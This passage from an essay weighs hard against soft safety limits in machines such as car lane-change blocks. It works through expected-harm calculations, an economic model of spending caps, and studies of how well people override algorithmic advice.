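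In this example the odds are 950 to 999, or 0.95, and 0.95 × 0.3 × 1,000 gives 285. As with the drunk-driving detector, the odds would improve if the limit applied only to people who make an unsafe attempt one time in 50. They would rise to about 19 to 1, and a hard limit would then be the better choice until L reached roughly 5,800.

The comparison also depends heavily on b, the share who desist. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), a paper on clinical software, reports that clinicians overrode up to 96% of drug safety alerts. If only 4% of drivers desisted, a soft limit would prevent almost no harm, and the hard limit would be better for any L up to about 920. But an override rate is not the same as 1 − b, because it includes people who rightly dismissed a false alert, while b covers only those who were about to do something unsafe. A hospital that used the raw rate would underestimate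 how well its soft warnings work.

Some of these quantities affect one another, although the formula treats them as fixed. People learn to override warnings that are often false, which lowers b. A more sensitive setting raises both d and f, so a designer would normally make a hard limit act later than a soft one. L is an average, and one disaster among a thousand trivial delays can account for most of it without appearing in any trial.

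Another possible drawback is that drivers stop checking their mirrors. According to Inagaki, Japanese regulators worried about such overreliance, and in 2011 the country's pre-crash braking systems were designed only to soften collisions, not avoid them. He doubted that drivers would come to rely on emergency braking. It acts for a few seconds at most, so drivers can't use the time it saves for anything else, and they would be trusting their lives to a system they have hardly ever seen work.

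If he is wrong, soft limits lose more of their benefit. If either limit made drivers so careless that p doubled to 0.002, then at an L of 50 the hard limit's benefit over the original situation would fall only from 0.90 to 0.85, because the computer would still stop nearly all the additional unsafe attempts. The soft limit's benefit would fall from 0.66 to 0.32.

### Choices people would stand by

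So far, L covers only safe actions that the machine blocks by mistake. A limit can also correctly detect a dangerous action that the person would still choose if attentive and informed. Let q be the share of correctly stopped people who would still choose the action, and V the value of leaving that choice to them. A hard limit then loses a further pdqV. A soft limit loses almost nothing, because these people can override it.

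If q is 0.2 and L is 50, the hard limit remains the better option until V reaches about 1,290. The value of each choice would have to exceed the harm of the crash to change the result.

Weighing harm prevented against choice removed may be the wrong comparison when the only person at risk is the one choosing. If he understands the danger and goes ahead anyway, he has judged the choice to be worth more than the harm he risks. A designer who counts that harm in full but gives the choice a smaller value has already rejected his judgment. He can't make the same argument when other people are at risk, because he isn't entitled to accept injuries on their behalf.

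There is a reasonable case for weighing freedom and injuries on one scale. People accept a little danger to get home sooner, and legislators set speed limits knowing that lower ones would save lives. Every threshold implies some exchange rate between safety and choice, whether or not the engineer writes it down, and writing it down lets others object to it.

Feinberg would reply that no number of small benefits to a competent adult can outweigh his say over his own life. There is also no good way to measure V. Faas and colleagues had people rate their autonomy from 1 to 7, but nobody knows how many points of lost autonomy are as bad as a broken leg. A manufacturer could choose whatever V justified the product it had already built.

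Practical losses such as time, money and missed exits can be measured on the same scale as injuries, so they belong in L. A person's authority over their own life is much harder to measure that way. It seems better to calculate how large V would have to be to reverse the decision, as above, and let the people affected judge whether it is that large. For a limit that stops only errors, q is close to zero, so the term is negligible however much anyone values freedom. People who disagree completely about paternalism can therefore still agree on stall protection near the ground.

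### When a cap beats both a ban and full discretion

Many actions come in degrees, so a designer can limit an action without blocking it entirely. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) works out when a simple cap is best. Its main example is saving. A worker expects to be tempted to overspend next year, but he may also have a real need, such as an urgent repair, that nobody else can verify. If he fixes his spending now, he can't pay for the repair, but if he sets no limit, he will spend too much.

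Next year he will maximise θU(c) + βW(k), where c is his spending, k is his saving, U and W are the satisfaction each brings, and θ is how pressing his needs are. Temptation makes β less than 1, so he gives saving less weight. Today he would prefer his later self to maximise θU(c) + W(k). A tempted man with need θ therefore spends like an untempted man with the larger need θ/β.

Suppose β is 0.8 and nobody's need can exceed 1.5. A man with a need of 1.4 will want to spend as though it were 1.75, which no real need could justify. Nothing is lost by stopping him from spending that much, so some cap is always worth having. Amador and colleagues prove that the best cap goes further and also restricts some people whose spending a real need could have justified. The cap begins to bind at the need θ\* for which

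θ\*/β = the average need of everyone whose need is at least θ\*.

In other words, the cap allows the amount that suits the average person who reaches it. If needs are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, this gives:

| β | Need at which the cap begins to bind | Share of people restricted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no temptation) | 1.5 | None |
| 0.9 | 1.23 | 27% |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | Everyone |

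A person with no bias needs no limit. When the bias is moderate, a cap works better than full discretion or none, because it prevents excess while leaving people free to act on what only they know. When the bias is large compared with the differences in people's needs, it is best to remove the choice and give everyone the same amount.

A simple cap is the best rule only if the number of people with a given need doesn't fall too steeply as the need grows. If β is 0.8, a 1% larger need can be at most about 6% rarer. When this condition fails, the rule-maker can do better by also forbidding a band in the middle of the range. Amador and colleagues also let the rule-maker demand a sacrifice from people who want more, somewhat as a soft limit demands effort. Demanding a sacrifice never improves on a simple cap when the condition holds, but it can help when needs come in three distinct sizes and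 the middle one is rare.

The same mathematics applies when one person restricts another for the other's own good, or when people ignore the harm they do to others. Speeding fits the second case fairly well. A driver has information the car lacks, such as whether he is taking someone to hospital, but he gives too little weight to other people's safety. A limiter set somewhat above the legal limit leaves room for real needs and blocks speeds that hardly any need could justify. The stronger the bias, the tighter the cap should be, which is another argument for stricter limiters on drivers with a record of extreme speeding.

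The proof that some cap is always worthwhile assumes that people's needs have an upper bound. Amador and colleagues show that full discretion can be best when needs have no upper bound and extreme needs are common enough, because people who ask for a great deal often do need it. Rogers made essentially the same argument about airliners when he said that no list of emergencies is complete. To answer him, Airbus would need evidence that pilots who demand more than 2.5 g are usually wrong to do so.

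The model covers biased choices but not slips. A driver who presses the wrong pedal isn't giving too much weight to anything.

### Whether people override machines well

An override helps only if people use it when the machine is wrong and not when it is right. Most of the evidence on whether they do this comes from software that advises officials, so it applies only indirectly to a pilot with two seconds to act.

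*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the best-known encouraging case. From August 2016, hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, saw a risk score from 1 to 20 when deciding whether to investigate a report of child abuse or neglect. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home scored 18 or more, the software flagged the case for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop it. A technical fault then fed wrong data into some of the scores, creating an experiment that would have been unethical to set up on purpose.

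Workers investigated 66% of all flagged cases, but only 57% of those that the software had flagged by mistake. They were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases displayed with scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. Of the cases they investigated in that range, more than half of the underscored ones led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

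That is a partial success, since the workers still went along with most of the mistaken flags. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could hear the caller's account and look up the original records, and that they had learned the job before the score existed. Staff who started after the score was introduced might do worse.

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, was much more pessimistic. He compared 41 policies that rely on human oversight with research on how people use algorithms. He acknowledged the Allegheny result, but found that people mostly override algorithms in harmful ways. American judges often set aside recommendations to release defendants, and some were harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same risk score. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as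 often as they were. Explaining the algorithm didn't reliably help, and sometimes made people trust its mistakes more.

The two findings are compatible. Judges and hotline workers both have information that the software lacks, but judges may also lean towards detention, since a released defendant who commits a crime makes the news. In Amador and colleagues' terms, discretion helps when private information outweighs bias, and that balance may differ between the two jobs.

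Green warned that a right to override can excuse a bad system and shift the blame to the person using it. He wanted agencies to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval, before adopting an algorithm. His review gives little reason to expect that overseers will make good use of the override in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act.

Later research is more mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that judges often override algorithms. It also describes a study of 62 judges in which some made better decisions than the algorithm recommended, perhaps because they picked out the relevant facts from additional information. The evidence is weak overall. In one meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, more than half had a serious risk of bias. *Better Together?* (2025), a randomised trial in child protection, concluded that an algorithm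 can improve decisions even when workers don't follow it mechanically. It also suggested that simpler tools might work better than elaborate ones designed to get around human biases.

Some experiments compare strict and lenient limits. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023), a computer made a shortlist of possible labels for an image. Under the strict version, people had to choose from the shortlist, while under the lenient version they could choose another label. The strict version gave consistently better results. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) explains that people who could choose other labels gained fewer correct answers when the shortlist omitted the right label than they lost when the shortlist included it.

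This supports hard limits only where all mistakes are about equally serious. Every mislabelled image was equally serious, so the researchers could just count them. With a safety limit, one pilot who overrides a false stall warning may save 200 people, which could outweigh many needless overrides that do little harm.

A hard limit can also leave people several options. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play a game in which they fought a forest fire on a map of 100 tiles, choosing one burning tile at a time to put out. An AI scored the burning tiles and blocked any that scored too far below the best. The researchers varied how strict it was. At the best setting, which allowed only tiles that scored close to the top one, players did about 30% better than players with a free choice and 2.3% better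 than the AI playing alone.

The software in the drone experiment was perfect, but the fire-fighting AI was only good, so leaving people a few nearly equal options slightly improved the result. However, the fire-fighting task was a toy game, and the researchers found the best setting by testing dozens of them on players, which a carmaker can do in a simulator but not on the road.

### Six questions, and a lane change

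These considerations can be put as questions for anyone who is deciding whether to install a limit:

1. Would the people it stops accept being stopped, if they were attentive and informed?
2. If some would not, who else might be hurt by letting them go ahead?
3. When the limit acts, how often is it right?
4. What happens to someone it stops wrongly, and can they recover in time?
5. How much protection would a softer limit give up?
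6. Who will find out about its mistakes, and who can correct them?

The first question is whether the people affected would endorse the limit. If nearly everyone would accept it, there is no need to put a value on the lost freedom, and the remaining questions are mainly about engineering. If many people would stand by the choice it blocks, the designer has to justify the limit by harm to others before error rates matter.

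The lane-change block does well at first. Nearly every driver it correctly stopped would accept the block. The main exception is a driver swerving to avoid something worse, who puts the people in the next lane at risk but may be saving a life.

With the invented figures, about half the interventions would be mistakes. A manufacturer could measure the real proportion by running the software in ordinary cars without letting it intervene, and recording when it would have acted. Most wrongly blocked drivers would lose only a few seconds, but one with a stopped lorry ahead might have no time to recover. If one wrong block in 20 ended in a crash costing 1,000 and the rest cost 20 each, L would average 69. The hard limit would still do better, by 0.88 to 0.66.

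That calculation assumes that drivers leave the limit on, but the drivers in the simulator did not fully accept a hard block even when it was never wrong. At an L of 69, the soft limit would prevent more harm overall if more than about a quarter of drivers disabled the hard limit while everyone kept the soft one. Drivers who feel the wheel stiffen also learn that something is wrong, and most drivers who learn of a car beside them will give up the lane change, so b may well be higher than 0.7.

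A manufacturer should therefore start with the soft limit and record what happens when drivers push through it. If the lane usually turns out to be clear, the software is too sensitive. If drivers often push into occupied lanes, the manufacturer should try a stiffer wheel or an earlier warning before it considers blocking the steering.
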